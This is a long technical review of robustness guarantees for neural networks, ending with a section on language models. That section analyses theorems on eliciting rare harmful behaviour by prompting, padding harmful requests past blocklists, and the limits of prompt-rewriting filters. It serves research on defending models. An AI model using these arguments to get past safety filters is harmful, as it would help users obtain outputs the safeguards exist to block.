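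In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva wrote that, as far as they knew, work on robustness did not account for disallowed inputs, such as an elderly person with a young person's age. They suggested that future work might re-examine robustness with such constraints. Their remark was already out of date for attacks. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features an attacker can change and 38 considered structural constraints. Thirteen handled both, along with relationships between features, and another five handled only relationships. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) applies a stricter standard and credits only Simonetto and colleagues with supporting the relationships found in realistic tables.

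The remark is more accurate for proofs. Izza and Marques-Silva cite Reluplex and *DeepSafe*, which both restrict inputs to boxes or balls, and *DeepSafe* also includes an expert's rule about which counterexamples are valid. But neither has general rules relating features to each other, and the usual verifiers of global robustness cover a plain box of inputs.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) includes rules relating input bits to one another in a proof. Its networks consist of logic gates and accept only bits. A number is encoded as a run of ones followed by zeros, so 1100 is valid and 1010 is not. Twenty bits can form about a million patterns, but only 21 of them are valid numbers. For a category, exactly one bit must be 1. In the proof, both the base point and the perturbed point must follow these rules. Because the rules come only from the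 encoding, they would still allow an input that describes a 19-year-old with twenty years of experience.

### Requiring a minimum confidence

When nobody can write rules for the inputs, a proof can use the network's confidence to choose which inputs to cover. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that meaningful images generally have no formal description, so they cover every possible image, including noise, that the network classifies with enough confidence.

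Confidence in a label here means the amount by which its score exceeds the next highest score. A network is robust at threshold δ if no permitted change alters the label of any input classified with confidence of at least δ. The program searches for the smallest such δ. It tightens a lower and an upper bound on that value, so if it runs out of time it still returns a range that contains the true value.

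The threshold must be low enough for real images to reach. The table shows results for a 550-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. All figures are percentages of the largest lead any input can reach, averaged over pairs of digits. The most confident images in the dataset reach 30%.

| Change to the image | Threshold needed for all inputs | Highest lead at which an image in the dataset changed label |
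|---|---|---|
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0% |
| Brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 15–22% | 4% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 12% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 18% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% | 11% |

The guarantee covers many real images for the black square, but typically none for the rotation, which requires a lead of 80%. No image in the dataset comes close to that. The threshold must be so high because some images unlike any in the dataset get a large lead and still change label when rotated, and the proof cannot exclude them without a way to say which images are meaningful. A lead above 11% was enough for the 70,000 images in the dataset, but this figure comes from a sample and does not guarantee the same for new images.

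The same problem can leave a proof that is correct but covers no valid inputs. Kresse and colleagues also searched for the lowest safe confidence threshold and checked whether any valid input reaches it. On census data, with each numerical feature allowed to move by four or five steps, no valid input reached the threshold for any of the networks. Kresse and colleagues adapted their definition of confidence-based robustness from Athavale and colleagues, who, they note, did not make this check.

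### Images from a generator

Another way to describe realistic images is to train a generative model, which learns from a dataset to produce similar images. The allowed inputs are then the images the model can produce, or those to which it assigns a high likelihood. A verifier could treat the generative model and the classifier as one long network and check a range of the generative model's inputs.

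The boundary argument may still apply. If the generator turns a continuous range of hidden numbers into images without sudden jumps, its images form one connected set, and a classifier that gives them more than one label must have a boundary among them. A generator that also takes the class as an input can produce a separate set for each class, but these sets may still touch.

The best evidence on whether generators describe realistic images accurately comes from software testing. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three of the programs that create new images to find a classifier's mistakes. They trained a generative model on the classifier's training data and counted a test image as invalid if the model could not reconstruct it well. They set the cutoff by comparing the training data with a different dataset.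 On average, 42% of the programs' images were invalid.

Invalid images also distort measures of how thorough a test is. Testers often measure thoroughness by the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate. In one case, adding invalid images raised this share from 69% to 81%, although such images show little about how the network handles real inputs.

The figure of 42% depends heavily on the generative model's check of which inputs are valid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared the same kind of automatic check with the opinions of 220 people. It counted an image as valid if people could assign it one of the classifier's labels. Every image tested had fooled the classifier.

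| Images and test program | Automatic check accepts | People accept | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits, DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| House numbers, Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Photographs, Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The check rejected many digits that people could read easily, often because the background was no longer completely black. Dola and colleagues also included DeepXplore and DLFuzz in their tests, so people would probably have accepted many of the images in their 42%. On photographs, the check accepted everything, including incoherent patches, because it had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. The 60% for photographs comes from only ten images on which two people agreed, but a check that accepts every image can't define an allowed set.

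Overall, two automatic checks matched people's judgements in 78% of cases. Riccio and Tonella also found that, on average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original label. Sinvad, for example, produced readable house numbers, but usually of a different digit from the original, so an answer counted as a classifier's mistake may be correct.

Newer generators have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared three types of generator. In one test, a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, produced 95 images of house numbers that a classifier got wrong. People recognised only 22 of them as house numbers, and only four still showed the original digit. The same type of model did much better with pictures of pizza, where all 73 images that fooled the classifier were valid and 63 still showed pizza.

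Invalid images tend to be more common among a classifier's apparent failures than among generated images overall. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language models and image generators to alter photographs, people judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images kept their label, compared with only 82.7% of the images that the classifier appeared to get wrong. A verifier that searches a generator's whole output for a counterexample would be even more likely to find invalid images.

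Generators also do poorly on tabular data. The review of attacks on tabular models cites a study in which up to 99% of generated records broke the rules of the data. Where explicit rules are available, they describe the allowed inputs better than a generator does.

### When an input breaks the rules

A proof over a set of allowed inputs gives no information about inputs outside that set. Ordinary software often checks its inputs before using them. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square root function, which should report an error when it receives a negative number. A neural network accepts any input of the right size, so an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal, possibly with high confidence.

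Something outside the network must therefore enforce the rules. Simonetto and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit only records that satisfy them. Some rules are easy to enforce. A program that turns an age into a run of ones and zeros will never produce an invalid pattern, unless the attacker can change the bits afterwards. A lender can calculate the installment itself and ignore the figure on the form. For other rules, a program can check each record before passing it to the network.

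Such a test also extends a guarantee on the allowed inputs to the whole feature space. If a classifier is globally robust on the allowed inputs at radius ε, and a program returns ⊥ for every other input, the combined system meets Leino and colleagues' definition of global robustness for classifiers that can decline to answer. In the two-interval example, the combined system declines every input between 0.4 and 0.7 and is robust at every radius below 0.3. If values like 0.55 occur in practice, the rules are wrong to exclude them, but the system declines those inputs instead of giving unreliable answers.

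A runtime check can test whether an input is consistent, but not whether it is true. An applicant who invents an age and a matching work history will pass. A faulty sensor may report a distance that is wrong but within the permitted range. For images, the check is itself a classifier, with the errors that Riccio and Tonella measured.

In vehicle and aircraft engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes weather, geography, time of day and road features among these conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same term in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Under the SAE standard, leaving the domain triggers a fallback. A level 3 system asks a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a safe state without a person's help, for example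 by stopping.

These domains describe conditions in the world, but a verifier needs rules about the numbers that reach the network. An operational design domain that allows sunny days on certain roads doesn't define which arrays of pixels a camera could produce there, and it doesn't exclude a road sign image from those conditions with slightly altered pixels. Such conditions are much easier to translate into rules for a system like ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Limits on where and how fast the aircraft may fly directly give limits on these inputs, which a verifier can use and a simple program can check in flight.

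## Guarantees for most inputs

When nobody can write exact rules for the inputs, a guarantee can allow some failures and limit how often they happen. This requires a probability distribution over either the base points or the perturbations applied to them. The two choices give different guarantees, and a model can do very well on one and fail the other completely.

### Random inputs and random changes

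One guarantee draws the base point v from a data distribution D but still covers every perturbed point in the ball:

Pr[∃x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)] ≤ η, with v drawn from D.

Under a guarantee for most inputs, at most a fraction η of base points have an adversarial example within the radius. Changed-label risk and wrong-label risk have the same form, except that they use a true label instead of κ(v).

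The other guarantee fixes v and draws the perturbed point at random from the ball, often uniformly:

Pr[κ(x) ≠ κ(v)] ≤ t, with x drawn from the ball around v.

This is probabilistic robustness. It permits adversarial examples near v as long as they fill only a small share of the ball.

Suppose Model A has adversarial examples in every ball, but they fill only a millionth of each ball. Model B has none around 99% of base points, but it changes its answer almost everywhere in the balls around the other 1%.

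| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base points with an adversarial example | 100% | 1% |
| Failing share of the ball at the worst base point | 0.0001% | almost 100% |
| Failing share of the ball on average | 0.0001% | about 1% |

Ordinary image networks behave more like model A, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. For example, the earlier rule labels an image of static "bright" if its 3,072 values add up to more than 1,536. If an image's total is 1,546, changing each value by a random amount of up to 8/255 typically shifts the total by about 1, so the chance of crossing the threshold is below one in a billion billion. An attacker who lowers every value by 8/255 reduces the total by about 96, which is more than enough to change the label.

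*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks on both measures. The table gives results on the small colour photographs for three of these networks, all of the same design.

| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Still correct after random changes of up to 0.03 | Still correct after random changes of up to 0.12 | Correct under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
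| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The two columns for random changes include only images that the network classified correctly before the change. Over all test images, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time after a small random change, compared with about 84% for the network trained on attacked images, which is the reverse of their ranking in those columns.

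Zhang and colleagues found that training on attacked images also improves resistance to random changes, while training on randomly changed images does little against strong attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for special methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) propose such a method anyway. During training, it finds perturbed images by a random search that favours those the network misclassifies, then gives slightly less weight to the images with the highest loss. For the larger of two networks, accuracy after strong random changes rose from 80.0% with standard adversarial training to 82.2%, but accuracy under one attack fell from 46.5% to 31.9%. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy after random changes rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, and accuracy under attack fell from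 24.0% to 17.3%.

The paper calls the loss under attack "nominal", although it is almost a third of the original accuracy in the first case. It attributes the loss to the weighting, but in its own tests, removing the weights left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. The cause is more likely the way the method searches for perturbed images.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent trials produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is above 3/n, this chance is below e⁻³, or about 5%. So if n trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%.

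This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features, the size of the network or the shape of the distribution, but the trials must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. A developer who retrains the model after finding a failure needs a fresh sample.

Each trial takes a single run of the network when it tests a random change to one base point. A trial that tests a random base point requires a proof that the whole ball around it contains no adversarial example, because a failed attack doesn't rule one out. At 1,000 seconds per proof, three million proofs would take 95 years of computing.

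Current image networks also have adversarial examples near so many test images that a test with no failures is unrealistic, but a tester can still estimate the failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. By this bound, the failure rate observed in 10,000 images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence.

A system that fails on only one input in a million will still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. For a 95% chance of no failure in a billion uses, the failure rate must be below about 5 in 100 billion. Showing this by sampling takes almost 60 billion trials without a failure.

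The failure rate also does not limit how often an attacker can cause a failure, because the attacker can search for one failing input and keep submitting it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare outputs because inputs that almost never occur in training can become common when the distribution changes, especially if someone changes it deliberately.

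Randomized smoothing can use random trials to support a worst-case guarantee, but only for the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The original network may still have adversarial examples within the certified radius.

### Combining the two probabilities

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use both probabilities in one measure. They ask how often a random base point has too many failures around it:

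Pr[more than a share t of the ball around v fails], with v drawn from D.

When t = 0, this is essentially the worst-case measure over base points. For small t, plain sampling is too slow. Two hours of sampling covered 100,000 random changes to each of 25 images but could not estimate shares as low as 10⁻¹⁰.

They therefore use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

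1. Draw 200 random points from the ball and measure how close each comes to changing the label.
2. Keep the closest tenth and copy them until there are 200 again.
3. Move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes a point further from a label change than the level reached in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough points change the label, then multiply the shares kept at each level.

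Nine levels are enough to estimate a share of one in a billion. With ten random moves per point at each level, the estimate takes roughly 18,000 runs of the network instead of billions.

The base points came from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. Li and colleagues ran splitting on 60 of 800 characters. For the other 740, they used a faster estimate based on the average and spread of the original label's lead under 200 random changes. They corrected this estimate with a line fitted to the 60 splitting results.

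About 95% of characters met a threshold of t = 10⁻⁵, 86% met 10⁻¹⁰ and 74% met 10⁻¹⁵. A character with a failing share between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ would almost never fail under random changes, but it still has adversarial examples.

"Certifying" is too strong for this, because sampling theory limits the error from using 800 characters to represent the whole distribution, but not the error in the fitted line. Splitting can also miss an isolated failing region if the points around it give no sign that a label change is near.

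In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object to thresholds like t because a tester can raise a model's score by choosing a lenient one. They propose tower robustness, the probability that the model is correct on a random point from the ball around an input drawn from D. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which averaging within each ball and then over all balls gives the overall average.

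To bound this average, they test whether the failing share around each image is at most κ, allowing an error probability of α. If a share A of images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α).

With the default values of 0.1 for both κ and α, the bound is only 73.6% even if every image passes. Smaller values can improve the bound but require more samples per image.

A tester can bound the same average more simply, without using κ, by drawing one random point around each of 10,000 test images and counting the correct answers. If 9,400 are correct, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 92.8% on tower robustness with 95% confidence.

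Mu and Lim also argue that a common approximation to their statistical test is unsafe, but their example doesn't show this. In the example, a model fails 2 of 30 trials and the tolerance is 1%. The approximation gives a lower limit of 1.5% for the failure rate, which they read as a reason to accept the model. But a lower limit above the tolerance is evidence against the model.

They compared six training methods on the colour photographs at a radius of 8/255. CVaR, which trains on the worst of a set of random changes, had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%. Standard adversarial training came second with just over 80%. But in *PRBench*, networks trained with CVaR had almost no accuracy under the strongest attacks. The order reverses because tower robustness increases with ordinary accuracy and is barely affected by adversarial examples that fill a tiny share of the ball.

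### Outputs too rare to sample

A million random samples with no failures cannot show whether the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton tested faster ways to estimate such probabilities on small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight specified distributions and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next.

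They measured token probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target output is more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each input. An input made 1,000 times as likely counts a thousandth as much. Another approach splits the model's final internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

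That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that doesn't need the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

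Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. This gave less biased estimates than recombination, but some were far too low because the method assumes a particular distribution of internal states. Recombination did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. A developer who fears missing a dangerous output may therefore prefer recombination despite its larger bias.

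Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from the most dangerous queries in a small test. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability among the queries shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst of 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

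They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

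### Objections to estimated distributions

Izza and Marques-Silva argue that an input distribution inferred from a negligible fraction of feature space may be wrong. This doesn't affect the 3/n calculation, which needs samples from the distribution but no estimate of it. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of feature space, just as pollsters don't need a larger random sample of voters in a larger country.

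The objection does apply when the samples come from a fitted generator, like the one that produced the handwritten characters. The result then covers only the generator's characters. If the generator's probability for some set of images is off by one percentage point, the failure rate on real images could be a point higher, so a claimed rate of one in a million would be meaningless.

Another objection is that an unlikely input is still possible. This is true, and how much it matters depends on who chooses the input. If an attacker chooses only the perturbation, a guarantee can be probabilistic over the base points and still cover every point in the ball around each one. Such a guarantee doesn't help if the attacker also chooses the base point.

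Their remaining objection is that logical verifiers have no clear way to take a distribution into account. But a verifier doesn't need one when the tester samples the base points, as in many of the verification contest's benchmarks. Li and colleagues also cite verifiers that do use a distribution. Some bound the failure probability layer by layer when the perturbed points follow a known distribution. Another translates a binarized network into a logical formula and estimates how many inputs make the network fail. These methods need an explicit distribution, and nobody can write one down for photographs.

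The input distribution can also change after testing, so a model with a failure rate of one in a million under D may fail more often in use. A distributionally robust guarantee limits the failure rate under every distribution Q in a stated family around D.

| Permitted shift from D to Q | Highest possible failure rate under Q |
|---|---|
| No set of inputs becomes more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
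| No set of inputs gains more than one percentage point of probability | about 1% |
| The relative entropy KL(Q‖D) is at most 0.1 | about 1.2% |

In each case, the worst shift moves as much probability as possible onto the inputs that fail. Even a shift of one percentage point can multiply this failure rate by 10,000. None of the three families covers an attacker who keeps resubmitting one failing input.

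Another family contains every distribution produced by moving each base point drawn from D by at most ε. If any change from the original answer counts as a failure, the highest failure rate in this family equals the share of base points with an adversarial example within ε. A guarantee based on sampled base points that covers every perturbation within ε is therefore already distributionally robust over this family. The tester still has to choose how large a shift to allow, and cannot tell from data collected before a shift whether that choice was large enough.

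## Language models that accept any text

A language model accepts any sequence of tokens that fits into its context window, the most text it can process at once. Anyone can type any string into a chatbot, so nearly every point in its feature space is a possible input. The usual objection to unconstrained image inputs, that no camera would produce most of them, therefore doesn't apply to chatbots. Chatbot inputs also lack physical limits like the distances and speeds that can define which inputs a proof about an aircraft system must cover.

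### No agreed distance and no label

Local robustness requires a way to measure small changes, and text has no good one. Edit distance counts the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. But a single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on attacks against language models therefore usually sets no limit on distance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) adds that earlier robustness metrics ignore the fact that language models take discrete inputs and produce answers one token at a time.

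Without a distance, a guarantee has to take a different form. Let X be the set of prompts it covers and q(x) the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. The guarantee is then

∀x ∈ X: q(x) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest acceptable probability. This formula doesn't compare pairs of inputs, so the boundary argument doesn't apply to it. A useful model could satisfy it for every possible prompt by answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

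Someone still has to decide which answers are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues note that people disagree about this and that developers train their models to follow different policies. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges did little better than guessing.

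One way to measure distance between sentences is to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model can then be verified on every point in a ball around that embedding. Casadio and colleagues found in *NLP Verification* (2024) that such balls contain few real sentences, so a proof may cover infinitely many points but hardly any text a person could write. The boxes in the verification contest's sentence-filter benchmark have the same limitation, although each contains at least a few real sentences.

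### Making a rare behaviour likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model shows a behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can make that behaviour likely. They treat the model as a probability distribution P over texts and split it into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

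The weight α is the share of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt s changes this share according to Bayes' rule, so the odds of P₋ against P₊ become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes four assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
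- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence increases the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average, however long the text already is.
- Prompts can be as long as the proof requires.

Then for any ε > 0, some prompt lowers the model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of

(1/β) (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough.

Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence adds exactly β = 5 to the logarithm. The badly behaved part's share is then 0.015% after one sentence, 2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. If α were a million times smaller, reaching the same share would take fewer than three extra sentences. If the assumptions hold, training that makes a behaviour much rarer therefore gives little protection.

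The theorem extends to some common safeguards. If a developer puts fixed safety instructions before every prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If a program generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only ln(n)/β, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for models in the Llama family, using separately trained models in place of P₋ and P₊ because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model. For Llama 2 13B, trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough to bring out one unwanted behaviour, and the model's behaviour did change at about that length. β was about five times higher than before this training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but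 easier to bring out.

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour, although the abstract describes the result as applying to any behaviour that has one. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Rudeness would then have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. This model has no part P₋ that satisfies the assumptions. A large share of the sentences from P₋ would have to be rude however long the text became, but the probability that the model produces such a text shrinks towards zero as the length grows, so P₋ cannot have a fixed weight α above zero.

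Wolf and colleagues defend the split by noting that one can always divide a model's distribution according to the sources of its training text. But this doesn't guarantee that one part behaves badly after every prompt. If a model's average score stays above γ + ε whatever the prompt, the theorem implies that the model has no such part. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular model is vulnerable and need evidence from experiments.

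### Harmless padding

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) tries to prove that no set of safeguards can block every harmful prompt. The argument starts with the set Γ of all prompts that a given policy treats as unacceptable and blocks. If Γ were finite, it would have a longest member, but adding harmless text to that prompt would give a longer one that is still unacceptable. Γ is therefore infinite.

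This step assumes that prompts can be arbitrarily long and that the added text never changes whether a prompt is acceptable. It also doesn't show that blocking is difficult, since a one-line program can recognise every text that contains a particular word, even though there are infinitely many such texts.

To prove the impossibility, Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n". For a large enough n, such a statement is true of infinitely many prompts x in Γ, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. If a checker could prove it for some x, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and then output that prompt. The program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for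 a large n it would be shorter than n, which contradicts the proven statement.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that prints it. Γ also contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so the safeguards have already stopped every prompt in the proof.

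A second version of the theorem covers finite context windows, and its proof considers two cases. In one, short programs can output every prompt in Γ, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker can't prove the statement, but a checker that works correctly shouldn't prove a false statement.

Padding explains why a list of known harmful prompts is a weak defence. If ten sentences can be placed before a harmful request, each chosen from 1,000 harmless ones, there are 10³⁰ padded versions of that request, so a filter has to recognise the request itself. Vassilev's advice to search for new harmful prompts and keep updating the policy is sensible even without the theorem.

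### Filters that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's answer departs from its intended behaviour, and call the prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. They then prove that no filter D can have all three of these properties:

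- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt x.

The proof assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But its score is not below the threshold, so the filter isn't complete. The general proof finds a prompt like this at the edge of any safe region.

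In the boundary argument, as in the trilemma, the failure occurs where two regions of a connected space meet. The boundary argument allows the classifier's label to change abruptly and reaches a contradiction by requiring robustness within some positive radius. The trilemma uses no radius but requires the filter to be continuous. Neither argument works if there is a gap between the two regions. Refusing to answer also avoids both results, because a filter that blocks prompts at or above the threshold does not rewrite them continuously.

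The failure that the trilemma guarantees may also be harmless, because it is a prompt that scores exactly τ. In the example, a filter that replaces every number above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and keeps every score at or below 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 is acceptable, this filter does everything its designer wants. Bhatt and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold at which the answers are still benign.

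A stronger theorem in the paper shows that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. It applies only if the score rises more steeply than ℓ(K + 1) at the edge of the safe region, where K limits how much the filter can stretch distances between prompts and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the filter's rewrites change the score. The theorem therefore applies mainly to filters whose rewrites have little effect on the score.

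Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a grid of prompt types for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 66 of the 82 cells with data were unsafe. For a filter that does nothing, the theorem trivially predicted that the same 66 cells would stay unsafe. They then designed a filter that moves prompts but barely changes their scores. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Filters that could move a prompt up to eight grid steps towards safety left no unsafe cells. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to continuous filters, because these filters make jumps.

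Real prompts are discrete. Any two different strings are at least one edit apart, so the space of strings is not connected and every filter meets the continuity requirement. Bhatt and colleagues give a discrete counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which a filter that turns the unsafe prompt into the safe one has all three properties.

The trilemma paper shows that one can always extend scores for finitely many prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, where the trilemma holds. But the point where this function reaches the threshold may not match any text, like most points in a ball around a sentence embedding.

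Bhatt and colleagues also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a filter that preserves utility and is complete must give the same output for at least two different prompts. The filter turns any unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) itself unchanged, so both prompts produce the output D(u). This is true of any filter that works by replacing harmful prompts. They point out that any program that logs or investigates attacks must therefore receive the prompts before the filter does.

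Bhatt and colleagues used a computer to check the proofs of about 360 theorems. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumption that the space of inputs is connected is false for text. Other theorems about filters don't need that assumption. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt.

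### Limits on prompts and behaviour

A deployed model has a fixed context window, and its developer may restrict the input format further or try to make a harmful behaviour impossible. The table shows which parts of each argument still hold under these conditions.

| | Fixed context window | Restricted input format | Harmful behaviour has probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Holds if the required prompt fits | Holds only if the format allows such a prompt | Does not apply, because α is zero |
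| Padding argument | A huge but finite number of padded prompts | Fails if the format has no room for extra text | No harmful prompt exists to pad |
| Defense trilemma | Only the result for finite sets remains | Only the result for finite sets remains | Does not apply, because no prompt is unsafe |

Wolf and colleagues' theorem depends heavily on the size of the window. With β = 5 and an α of one in a million, a limit of two sentences would keep the badly behaved part's share at around 2% in the example above. But if 100 sentences fit, the theorem would guarantee a prompt that works unless α were below about 10⁻²¹⁵. Wolf and colleagues mention limits on prompt length as a possible safeguard in theory. Even a strict limit would not by itself rule out a prompt that works, because the formula gives a sufficient length and shorter prompts may also work.

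It is hard to give any output a probability of exactly zero if the model samples freely, because the standard last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. A developer can make some outputs impossible by removing unlikely tokens before sampling or by always choosing the most likely one. A program can also delete a particular password from every answer. The model might still reveal the password in another form, such as a translation or a code, so whether the deletion prevents every leak depends on how one defines a leak.

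The threshold can also determine whether any prompt is unsafe. For GPT-5 mini, Bhatt and colleagues report a highest score of exactly 0.5, so at τ = 0.5 no prompts were unsafe and the trilemma didn't apply. When they collected new data and set τ to 0.3, seven of 14 cells were unsafe.

A fixed context window makes the set of prompts finite, so in principle a developer could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, and testing a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. A form with five menus of 20 options each allows only 3.2 million prompts, so a developer could test every one. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, those tests would prove how it responds to every prompt the form allows.

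### When a program can verify a transformer

If a set of inputs is too large to test one by one, a verifier would have to analyse the model itself. Most language models are transformers, and theorists have studied whether any program can determine if a given transformer accepts at least one input. A verifier for harmful behaviour has to solve a problem of this kind, with "accept" meaning "respond harmfully".

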